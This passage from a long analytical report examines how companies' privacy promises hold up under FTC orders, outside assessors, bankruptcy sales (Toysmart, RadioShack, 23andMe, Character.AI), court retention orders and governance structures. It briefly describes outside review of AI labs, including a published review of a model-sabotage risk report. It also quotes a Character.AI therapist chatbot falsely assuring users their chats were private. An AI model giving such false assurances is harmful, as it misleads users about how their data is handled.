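The consent clause also had an exception for sharing that another user initiated, as long as it stayed within the first user's privacy settings. This arguably covered sharing by a friend who installed a quiz. When the FTC finally brought a case, it relied on the ban on misrepresentation and the duty to run a privacy programme, not the consent clause.

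The FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation between 2012 and 2018 despite numerous complaints, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*. The FTC confirmed an investigation only in March 2018, after a whistleblower went to the press. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap" by letting companies under orders hire their own reviewers.

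### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) alleged that the company had used deceptive disclosures and settings to undermine users' privacy choices, and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

Facebook still chooses and pays its assessor under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), but the assessor must now look for gaps and weaknesses, cite the evidence for each finding and avoid relying mainly on what managers say. Facebook must send every assessment to the FTC within ten days. A board committee of independent directors meets the assessor each quarter, partly without managers present, and Facebook cannot remove the assessor unless a majority of that committee agrees.

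Facebook must also review the privacy risks of each new product before launch. If it confirms that an outside app has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. If this rule had existed in 2015, Facebook would have had to report Kogan's app.

Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and he personally faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. But he may rely on his own knowledge, assurances from his staff and summaries of their reports. A prosecutor would probably have to show that he knew about a problem, which is hard to prove in a company of that size.

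The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement three to two. The majority argued in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that the penalty far exceeded what the agency could expect to win after years of litigation. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that the order did not change Facebook's business model or its incentive to collect data. The settlement also released Facebook, its officers and its directors from every consumer-protection claim the FTC knew of before 12 June 2019.

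### The fight over changing the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, saying that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. PwC had reported nothing comparable, so the stricter terms may have produced a more critical assessor. However, the FTC was quoting the findings that helped its case. Meta called the allegations "without merit" and said that by the end of 2023 it would have spent $5 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*.

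The proposal would have barred Meta from using minors' data to target ads or feed its algorithms. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, Meta also could not have launched new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. The assessor, whom Meta pays, could therefore have delayed a launch.

Meta answered that only the court that had approved the settlement could change it. Judge Timothy Kelly ruled that he had no power to intervene, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025. The FTC had meanwhile decided, in January 2025, that it could modify the order itself, and Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become its chair, agreed. Swift (2025), in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*, warned that sanctions might still be years away. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still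 telling a federal judge that only the court had jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The 2019 terms remain in force, and the dispute over who may change them has lasted three and a half years.

A state court has imposed a much larger penalty for the same scandal. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies concerned Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica, so a company can mislead the public about its checks as well as its data. The jury counted more than 43 million violations of state law, probably because so many residents saw the statements. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* (Vanian, 2026) reports that the penalty came to $219.5 billion, at $5,000 per violation,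 and that the judge reduced it to $25 billion. Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal.

### Twitter after Elon Musk's purchase

Twitter signed its first FTC order in 2011, after serious security lapses. In May 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order, because it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for account security. Elon Musk bought the company that October.

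Within weeks, layoffs and resignations had emptied the teams that protected user data. The chief privacy officer and chief compliance officer were among those who left. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote to Congress in February 2024 that Twitter had no one left who was responsible for adapting its data practices to the order. A departing privacy and security expert testified that Twitter had launched its paid service, Twitter Blue, too quickly for a proper review.

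In December 2022 Musk wanted to let outside journalists search Twitter's internal records for the "Twitter Files" articles. According to testimony that Khan cited, he told staff to give one of them "full access to everything at Twitter". The company assigned the journalist a laptop and an internal account, and planned to grant more privileges than an ordinary employee had.

Security staff thought giving journalists direct access to the systems could expose private user information and violate the FTC order. Two of them, Andrew Sayler and Seth Wilson, said they declined to give the journalist Bari Weiss such access, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Instead, employees searched the systems on the journalists' behalf. When FTC staff learned this, they dropped that line of inquiry.

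Khan's letter was also a defence of her agency, which Republicans in Congress had accused of harassing Musk. They objected in particular to the FTC's demand that Twitter identify every journalist who had received access. But the central facts come from sworn testimony by people who were there. Their account suggests that an order can work without a fine or an assessor's report, by giving employees a legal reason to refuse an instruction, but that this protection is fragile, since it depended on a few experienced people who had not yet left. Twitter later asked a court to cancel or loosen the order and lost.

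### Posts on X and the Irish regulator

Musk renamed Twitter to X in 2023, and his AI company, xAI, developed a chatbot called Grok. In July 2024 users discovered that X had already switched on a setting that let it train Grok on their posts. An order against misleading people offers limited protection because X had changed its privacy policy the year before to say that it might use data for AI, and the posts were public.

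Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, went to the Irish High Court in August 2024, using an emergency power for the first time. It argued that training AI on users' posts put people's rights at risk, and it did not need to find that X had broken a promise. Within days X agreed to stop using European users' public posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. X made that commitment permanent in September, and the regulator ended the court case.

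X had already been using the posts for about three months, and the undertaking covered only that batch. As with WhatsApp, Europeans got a remedy that Americans did not. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully processed Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

### Five questions to ask about a checker

These cases suggest five questions about any outside checker: who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see, who receives its report and who can dismiss it. The arrangements for PwC were poor on nearly every point. Payment may matter least, since Facebook also paid the assessor who found gaps in its programme after 2019. Access and dismissal seem to matter more. An honest checker can still miss a problem if it sees only what managers choose to show, and DeepMind could dissolve its critical review panel when it reorganised.

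The table applies the questions to Facebook's assessors and to the main kinds of outside reviewer that AI labs use.

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Who receives the report | Who can dismiss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's assessor, 2012 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | Not specified | Facebook, and the FTC on request | Facebook |
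| Facebook's assessor, 2019 order | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and a board committee | Facebook | All relevant material that is not legally privileged | The FTC, the Justice Department and the board committee | Facebook, if the committee agrees |
| Anthropic's external reviewer | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | Not specified | The company's risk report, almost unredacted | The public | Not specified |
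| Anthropic's annual compliance reviewer | Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Government testing institute | The government | Taxpayers | What the lab agrees to provide | The lab and the government, sometimes the public | The lab can withdraw access |
| Certifier of AI management systems | The lab | The lab | Procedures and records | The lab, while the public sees a certificate | The lab |

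### Outside reviewers at AI labs

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires an outside organisation to review the report if one of the models has crossed a threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it will "work toward" regular outside review.

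When a review does take place, several of its terms are better than Facebook's in 2012. The trust must approve the reviewer, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on it for survival. The reviewer publishes its findings and can criticise both the report and the way Anthropic handled the review, as long as it leaves out confidential information. Fitbit users in Europe get no comparable public account of their trustee's work.

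Access is the weaker point, because the policy gives the reviewer no right to inspect systems, interview staff or rerun tests. The reviewer receives Anthropic's own account of the risks, and the company expects to spend "some time" answering questions. Facebook's 2019 order forbids an assessor to rely mainly on management's assertions, but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule. Anthropic may also divide the report among several reviewers, so perhaps none would see all of it. The review may also come too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve the report and decide whether to go ahead, then pass it to the board and the trust. The reviewer receives it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

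In at least one useful trial, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a review in October 2025 of an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. It says it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models.

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 the company finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A reviewer checking procedures would easily catch the delay, but noticing the weak tests takes someone who knows how to test models, and a weak test is more likely to hide a danger than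 a three-day delay. The policy does not say that Anthropic will publish this review.

Government institutes have the expertise and do not depend on labs for money. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and they published their results. But the agreements are voluntary and do not let either institute stop a release. A government can also change what its institute does. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and helping American companies compete.

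The most established form of commercial audit is certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. An accredited firm examines whether a company has suitable procedures for identifying and handling risks, then checks each year that the company still follows them. This audit resembles PwC's work at Facebook and has the same weakness, because a company can have well-documented procedures and still make a dangerous product.

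Fuller audits, in which an outsider examines a lab's models, security and internal decisions together, are still at an early stage. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to develop standards for such audits, but it does not plan to conduct them itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its July 2026 policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports, and it calls its own arrangement an experiment.

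### Software that outsiders can inspect

A company can also let outsiders check the software itself. Apple did this with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. A cloud AI service normally has to decrypt a request to answer it, so it cannot protect requests the way WhatsApp protects messages. Apple promised that its servers would use each request only to produce an answer, keep nothing afterwards, and prevent even Apple's engineers from seeing it.

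Suppose Ana asks her phone to summarise an email. Before sending it, the phone requests proof of what software the available servers are running. Each server's security chip signs a fingerprint of its software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. The phone checks the fingerprint against a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot delete any without outsiders noticing. If the fingerprint is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides Ana's internet address and makes it harder to steer her email to a tampered machine.

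The log would be of little use if nobody could examine the software it lists. Apple promised to publish the software for each version within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it also released the source code of some security components and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac. It offered up to $1 million for finding the most serious kinds of flaw. Any researcher can therefore check the software without being appointed by Apple, and Apple cannot dismiss them all.

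Customers still have to trust Apple in several ways. Apple designs the security chips that sign the fingerprints and writes the phone software that checks them. It publishes most of the server software as compiled code, which is much harder to study than source code. A new version may run for weeks before researchers can examine it, and although they may then find a flaw, they cannot prove that none remains.

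Even so, the design makes cheating riskier. To read requests secretly, Apple would have to put altered software in the public log, where researchers might find it, or compromise the chips or the phones. With an ordinary privacy policy, it could just change what its servers do. Meta and Google announced AI services with similar designs in 2025.

The method suits promises about data better than promises about safety. A fingerprint can show which program a server is running, but it cannot show whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The method also works poorly for a service that keeps chat histories or trains on conversations, because Apple's guarantee depends on deleting the data.

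### Apple's encryption in Britain

Apple makes another technical promise about iCloud, its online storage service. Since December 2022, customers have been able to turn on Advanced Data Protection, which extends end-to-end encryption to device backups, photos and notes so that Apple cannot read them.

The Washington Post reported that in January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such data for customers worldwide. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to issue these orders and forbids companies to reveal them. On 21 February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the United Kingdom. It said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, because Apple could not do it for them.

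Apple publicly withdrew this pledge in Britain rather than breaking it, and said it had never built a "backdoor" into its products and never would. Passwords and health data stayed end-to-end encrypted because their encryption does not depend on the optional feature. But British customers could no longer get the same protection from Apple for their photos and backups, even though the company's business model and leadership had not changed.

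Apple challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. That October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. Apple could not read files already protected by the encryption, but a government could still make it choose between weakening the feature and withdrawing it.

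## Bankruptcy and court orders

Apple could decide how to respond to the British order, but a bankrupt company has less control over its promises because it has creditors and needs a judge's approval to sell what it owns. A court can also order a solvent company to keep data it has promised to delete, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

### How a bankrupt company sells customer data

A company that files under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code keeps operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Its managers must try to raise money for creditors, which can mean selling customer data.

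The company often begins by signing a contract with an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. Other bidders can beat that offer at an auction, in which case the opening bidder may collect a "breakup fee" as compensation. Finally, the judge holds a hearing and can approve the sale "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes the assets without the seller's debts or most legal claims against the seller.

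Bankruptcy law has had a separate rule for personal data since 2005. If a company's privacy policy on the day it files prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders, the company can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, for example because the customers have agreed to it, or if a judge approves the sale after a hearing. Before the judge can approve it, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. The judge cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would violate another law.

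The ombudsman is an independent expert who tells the judge what customers could lose and how to reduce the harm, but cannot veto a sale. State attorneys general can object under their own consumer laws. They have some bargaining power even when their legal case is uncertain, because a long dispute costs a failing company money and may drive away the buyer. The judge can write conditions into the order approving the sale, which makes them binding on the buyer.

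The rule has a large gap. A company does not need an ombudsman if the policy in force on the filing date allows transfers, so one that expects to go bankrupt has a reason to rewrite its policy first, using the kind of amendment clause that most policies contain.

### Toysmart and RadioShack

Congress added the 2005 rule after the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had promised that customers' information would "never be shared with a third party". It shut down in May 2000 and advertised its customer list for sale.

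The FTC sued for deception in July and settled within two weeks. Under the settlement, Toysmart could sell the list only together with its whole website, to a company in a related business that agreed to follow Toysmart's privacy policy. The buyer would need customers' opt-in consent to change the policy for data Toysmart had already collected. If no such buyer appeared within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, finding even these terms too generous because "never" really means never. About forty states also objected, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the conditions before there was a buyer.

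In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid the creditors $50,000 and Toysmart destroyed the list. Toysmart kept its pledge, but largely because its wealthy owner could end an embarrassing dispute for very little money.

The electronics chain RadioShack had no such owner when it filed for bankruptcy in February 2015 with data on 117 million people. It had promised not to "sell or rent your personally identifiable information to anyone at any time", and signs in its shops made a similar promise about its mailing list. Texas led 38 states in opposing the sale of the data. Jessica Rich of the FTC, who had warned Facebook and WhatsApp the year before, wrote to the ombudsman recommending conditions like those in the Toysmart settlement.

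The buyer, General Wireless, was an affiliate of a hedge fund and had already taken over many of RadioShack's shops. It paid $26.2 million for the brand and the customer data together. In a settlement with the states, it accepted only seven of the 170 categories of data, and email addresses only for customers active in the previous two years. It received no payment card numbers, social security numbers or dates of birth. Customers could opt out, and General Wireless agreed to follow RadioShack's privacy policy and not to sell the data to anyone else.

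Judge Brendan Shannon approved the sale, which broke RadioShack's pledge as worded, although the settlement kept most of the data from the buyer, General Wireless. General Wireless itself went bankrupt in March 2017, less than two years after the sale, so customers also needed protection against a second sale.

### 23andMe

The DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025, when it held data on about 15 million customers. The company had warned in its privacy statement that it might sell or transfer personal information in a bankruptcy, and had promised that the statement would continue to apply under the new owner.

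This clause, read strictly, made an ombudsman unnecessary. But genetic data is unusually sensitive, since it also reveals things about relatives who never signed up, and the company agreed to an ombudsman after several states asked for one. The ombudsman was Neil Richards, a law professor.

The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. In *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), Arizona and other states opposed a sale. 27 states and the District of Columbia also sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's express consent. After another round of bidding, TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with an offer of $305 million.

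TTAM agreed to honour the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data and withdraw from research at any time. It also had to email customers before the sale closed, set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days and offer two years of free identity-theft monitoring. If TTAM is sold or goes bankrupt, it can transfer the genetic data only to a buyer that accepts the same policies. A similar clause could have helped RadioShack's customers in 2017.

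Most of the states accepted these terms. California and a few others still insisted on consent, but Judge Brian Walsh overruled them and approved the sale on 27 June 2025. Customers who objected could ask the company to delete their data, and about 1.9 million had done so by that June. The sale worked like an opt-out default, since customers' data went to TTAM unless they acted.

### Character.AI

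Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with AI characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The case went to Judge Shannon, who had approved the RadioShack sale.

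The company's privacy policy could be read in two opposite ways. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the line "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Another clause reserved the right to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of the company's assets. The US Trustee called that clause ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing data but not selling or transferring it. *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company argued in reply that the policy permitted the sale and made an ombudsman unnecessary, though it was willing to accept one in some circumstances.

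The Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, apparently while it was already trying to sell its assets. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Trustee wanted the company to document earlier versions and how it had told users about changes. If an earlier version ruled out such a transfer, applying the July version to older chats would change their terms retroactively.

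The chatbots had also assured some users that their conversations were private. When two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A chatbot's reply is not company policy, but a user in the middle of a conversation is more likely to read the reply than the policy.

At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson on 18 November, according to the list of filings in Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

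By then Character.AI had an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the bidder's founders had registered it in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI at first asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but then identified it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

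The signed contract gave users little protection. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order transferring chats and account data without new consent and freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about how it had obtained users' consent expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's template for the contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set in October for any buyer.

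On 20 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, as well as internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given some users. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those written by minors. They asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude this material and the models trained on it.

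Character.AI announced the result of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, on the grounds that Smirks and Pangs will run the service and users will keep their accounts and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and the associated data will not transfer.

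The court has not yet approved either deal. It postponed its hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. The ombudsman must report to the court before any assets change hands.

The exclusion of under-18s is a real concession, since the attorneys general had asked for it and the November contract did not offer it. But it may miss children who gave a false age, and the company's wording does not clearly cover the old chats of people who have since turned 18. It also does not cover the models that Character.AI trains on users' conversations. Jones notes that the FTC dealt with this problem in 2022, when it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with data from children under 13.

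Adults have less to rely on. In its announcement, a blog post, Character.AI described the buyer as "committed to maintaining" its privacy and safety standards, but this is the seller's description of the buyer's intentions. Users would find the commitment very hard to enforce unless the final contract or the court's order repeats it.

### How much the wording mattered

A promise never to share or sell data gave the objectors in the Toysmart and RadioShack cases a strong legal argument. Toysmart's customers kept all of their privacy, and RadioShack's kept much of it. 23andMe had reserved the right to sell data, so the states had to rely on genetic-privacy and property law, and the buyer got the data of everyone who did not ask for deletion. Each side could cite part of Character.AI's wording, and the company's buyer is due to get the adults' chats but not the children's.

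This order would make sense if stronger promises protect people better, but the money at stake could also explain it. Disney could have Toysmart's list destroyed for $50,000, whereas nobody was likely to pay $305 million to destroy 23andMe's database. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Weaker wording also didn't always lead to weaker terms. TTAM accepted a restriction on future sales even though 23andMe had told customers that it might sell their data. Who the buyer was and how persistent the states were probably mattered as much as the policy did.

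### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court interfered with OpenAI's promise to delete chats even though the company was not short of money. OpenAI had told users that it would remove conversations from its systems within 30 days of their deleting them, with exceptions that included legal obligations. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that the company was destroying possible evidence. People who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

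On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their requests and answers. Large customers with negotiated contracts kept a protection that ordinary users lost, as also happened when Anthropic changed its terms that August.

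District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. The company said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, and OpenAI went back to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep the chats it had already preserved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

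In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so this was not a sample of the chats that users had tried to delete during the summer of 2025. Those users lost control over how long OpenAI kept their chats, whereas the sampled conversations went to opposing lawyers under court confidentiality rules.

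### Promises a company abandons and promises a court overrides

RadioShack asked a judge for permission to break a privacy promise, while OpenAI opposed a court order that conflicted with its pledge to delete user data. Customers may suffer the same loss in both situations, but the remedies differ. Fines, inspections and better leaders can discourage a company from abandoning a promise, but they cannot help it resist a valid court order, because disobeying the order would also bring penalties. OpenAI's pledge had an exception for legal obligations, so OpenAI did not break it, but the court narrowed the pledge for about four and a half months.

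Bankruptcy can blur this distinction. Managers who would have honoured a promise in better times must answer to creditors. A judge approves the sale, but the managers proposed it. The company has still abandoned the promise, even if nobody there wanted to.

The surest protection against both bankruptcy and court orders is not to keep the data. Character.AI had an archive to sell because it stores every exchange on its servers, as TechSpot noted in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. A promise to delete chats after 30 days offers less protection, because a court can stop the deletion during that time. Zero retention protected data better in the OpenAI case, and a lab could go further by building a service whose operator cannot read the data. The drawback is that users lose their chat histories and the lab loses material for training and for investigating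 misuse.

A lab that does store chats can still prepare for bankruptcy by promising in its policy to transfer them only to a buyer that accepts the same terms, and only for users who opt in. It can also store minors' conversations separately and record which data went into which model, so that a judge can exclude specific data. It needs to take these steps, and delete whatever data it does not need, while it is solvent. After it files for bankruptcy, creditors have an interest in its data, and it may need the court's permission to destroy any of it.

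## Nonprofit control, benefit corporations and trusts

The people who run a company decide whether it takes such precautions while it is solvent, and its charter, the founding document it files with a state, determines who chooses those people. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so directors who keep an expensive promise answer to the people paying for it. Some companies have tried to change this by putting a nonprofit in charge, registering as a public benefit corporation or letting an independent trust appoint directors.

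### How a charter can protect a promise

Suppose an advertiser offers the imaginary photo-storage service a large sum for its customers' pictures. If the directors of an ordinary company refuse, the shareholders can replace them with people who will accept.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and they must use its assets for its stated purpose. It can own a business and appoint the people who run it. If the nonprofit's directors misuse its assets, the state attorney general can sue them, but customers and donors generally cannot. The attorney general enforces the nonprofit's purpose, not every promise the business makes. If the photo service's parent exists to promote photography, selling customers' pictures to pay for exhibitions might fit that purpose.

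Shareholders still elect the directors of a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and a stated public benefit. They could lawfully turn the advertiser down even if this cost shareholders money. They could probably also accept, because courts generally uphold an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one.

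A trust can hold a special share that lets it elect some of a company's directors. If the trustees have no money in the company, an advertiser's offer gives them no reason to replace a director who refuses it. The rest depends on the trust agreement, which the company's lawyers usually help write.

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | What they must pursue | Who can sue | Who can change the rules |
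| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | Usually the existing directors | The charitable purpose | The state attorney general, and sometimes a fellow director | The directors, though the attorney general can challenge a misuse of charitable assets |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Shareholders | A balance of profit, the people affected and a public benefit | Shareholders above the minimum holding | The board and shareholders, by vote |
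| Anthropic's trust, as designed in 2023 | Trustees choose some directors, and shareholders choose the rest | Trustees follow the trust's purpose, and directors strike the balance above | The company, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders | Trustees together with the board or shareholders, or a large majority of shareholders alone |

The column on lawsuits does not list customers. A charter can put people in charge who are more likely to keep a promise, but it does not let customers enforce that promise.

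### Signal and Mozilla

Signal, the messaging app whose encryption WhatsApp adopted, belongs to a nonprofit foundation. In 2016, a grand jury asked Signal for the names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses behind two phone numbers. One number had no account, and for the other Signal could provide only the dates the account was created and last connected. In 2021, federal prosecutors in California asked for a user's contacts, groups and call records, and Signal could again provide only those two dates.

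The foundation does not explain the first of these results, because Brian Acton and Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, set it up only in 2018, when Signal already kept almost no user data. Nonprofit ownership makes Signal less likely to change its design, since no shareholder would profit if it began to store metadata, and its founders cannot sell it for their own gain the way WhatsApp's founders did. But Signal depends largely on donations, and in 2023 it estimated that it would cost about $50 million a year to run by 2025. Signal has kept its pledge under legal pressure, but that does not show it would do so if donations fell seriously short.

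Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also has a nonprofit owner. Mozilla used to say on its website that Firefox didn't sell personal data ("Nope. Never have, never will"), and called this a promise. It removed that answer in February 2025, and users spotted the deletion in the website's public code. Around the same time, it published Firefox's first terms of use, which gave Mozilla a "nonexclusive, royalty-free, worldwide license" to use information that people typed or uploaded through the browser, to help them use the web as they indicated.

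After complaints, Mozilla explained that it did not sell data "in the way that most people think about" selling it. It said some laws define a sale very broadly, and that California's includes exchanging data for any "valuable consideration", not just money. Mozilla shares some data with partners to make Firefox commercially viable, for example in connection with ads on the new-tab page, and says it first removes identifying details or combines many users' data. On 28 February it rewrote the licence to cover only what users ask Firefox to do with their content and to state that Mozilla gains no ownership of it, but it did not restore the word "never" to its pledge about selling data.

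Mozilla replaced its pledge with a narrower description of what it does. Its legal explanation for the change is plausible but incomplete, since the California law it cited had been in force for five years. Mozilla was also expanding its advertising business while an antitrust case threatened the payments from Google that provided most of its income. Nonprofit ownership spares a company from shareholders who want higher profits, but Mozilla still had to pay its engineers. Signal's promise was safer because Signal had no data worth selling and no advertising business.

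### OpenAI's first two structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In April 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a policy statement separate from the legal charter it filed with Delaware. OpenAI wrote there that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets this description, so the promise is not binding.

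Research at this scale cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. On paper this was a strong safeguard, because investors supplied billions of dollars but elected none of the directors.

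### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, and no investor could veto the decision, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

But OpenAI's staff could leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. If the board had held out, it would have kept control of a company with few employees left. Altman was back within four days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

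The departing directors won two concessions when Altman did not immediately get his board seat back and the new board commissioned an outside review. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the trust and safety explanations overlap, because directors cannot check a safety promise if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

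### The restructuring of October 2025

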